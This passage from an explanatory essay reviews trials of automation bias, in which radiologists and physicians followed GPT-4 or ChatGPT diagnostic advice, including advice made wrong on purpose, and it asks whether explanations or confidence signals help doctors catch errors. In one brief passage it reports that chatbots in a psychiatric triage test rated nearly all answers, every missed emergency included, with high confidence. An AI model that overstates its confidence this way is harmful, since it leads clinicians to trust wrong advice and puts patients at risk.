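Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways, with different results. In one analysis, they kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists got about 90% of these cases right with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94% with the step-by-step explanation, compared with 78% without advice. The step-by-step format had no significant effect. However, the percentages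 are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and Spitzer and colleagues point out that this selection removes cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

The other analysis kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer. So the explanation may well have helped, but the estimated benefit depends on the method of analysis. When the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and IT skills instead, the advantage over the short answer was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

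Another result casts doubt on whether the radiologists were checking the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, errors in its step-by-step explanation did not make them less likely to agree with it. They agreed 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was not. They may have noticed the mistakes and agreed with the diagnosis anyway, which would be sensible if the scan supported it.

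The list of five diagnoses had the worst result. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that same wrong answer in at least 63% of cases, even though a list should protect against premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five diagnoses makes the list seem complete, so the doctor stops looking for a sixth.

That is plausible, but radiologists could give the same wrong answer as GPT-4 without having been persuaded by it. The top diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step format, and in some of the extra cases radiologists might have made the same mistake unaided. The group without advice saw the same 20 cases, so counting how often its members gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis would show how much of the agreement was due to the advice.

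GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists here too, so the step-by-step explanation did not close the gap seen in the other trials.

### Giving doctors wrong advice on purpose

A trial that relies on a model's own mistakes will have few wrong cases to study, so some researchers add mistakes deliberately. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

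Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so each fall combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Even so, doctors will evidently go along with a machine's mistake when it gives only a category and no persuasive argument.

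*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) applied this approach to language models. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, which was ChatGPT-4o according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry). The trial was designed to measure how much wrong advice harms diagnostic reasoning. It compared physicians who received advice with deliberate errors to physicians who received error-free advice, so it cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself.

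*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested a possible remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians, who each evaluated six vignettes. The trial's record on DecenTrialz describes two nudges for physicians using ChatGPT-5.1: a baseline figure for the model's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

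This is a sensible target, because a doctor with little time gains most by checking the advice that is most likely to be wrong. But the colours can help only if they reflect that likelihood. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test gave nearly all their answers high confidence ratings, including every missed emergency, so colours based on those ratings would not have warned doctors about the missed emergencies.

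Reviews of the wider evidence give little reason to expect explanations alone to stop doctors from following wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made correct decisions far more likely and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. According to the review, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer more to advice that is hard to verify. The review covers visual explanations, such as highlighted areas of an image, among others, so its finding about explanations may not apply fully to a written argument.

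To test the two hypotheses properly, a trial would need to vary independently whether the advice is correct and whether it comes with an explanation. In the aneurysm case, every doctor would see the same note. Half would receive the right advice, to call an ambulance, and half the wrong advice, to send the man home with painkillers for a kidney stone. Some doctors in each half would also see an explanation. The most important result would be how much the explanation raises or lowers the share of doctors given the wrong advice who send him home.

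The answer may depend on which explanation they read. One might attribute his low blood pressure to pain. That is a poor argument, but it would draw a doctor's attention to the reading if they had skimmed past it. Another might cite only his earlier stone and the pain in his side, so that doctor could still miss the low blood pressure.
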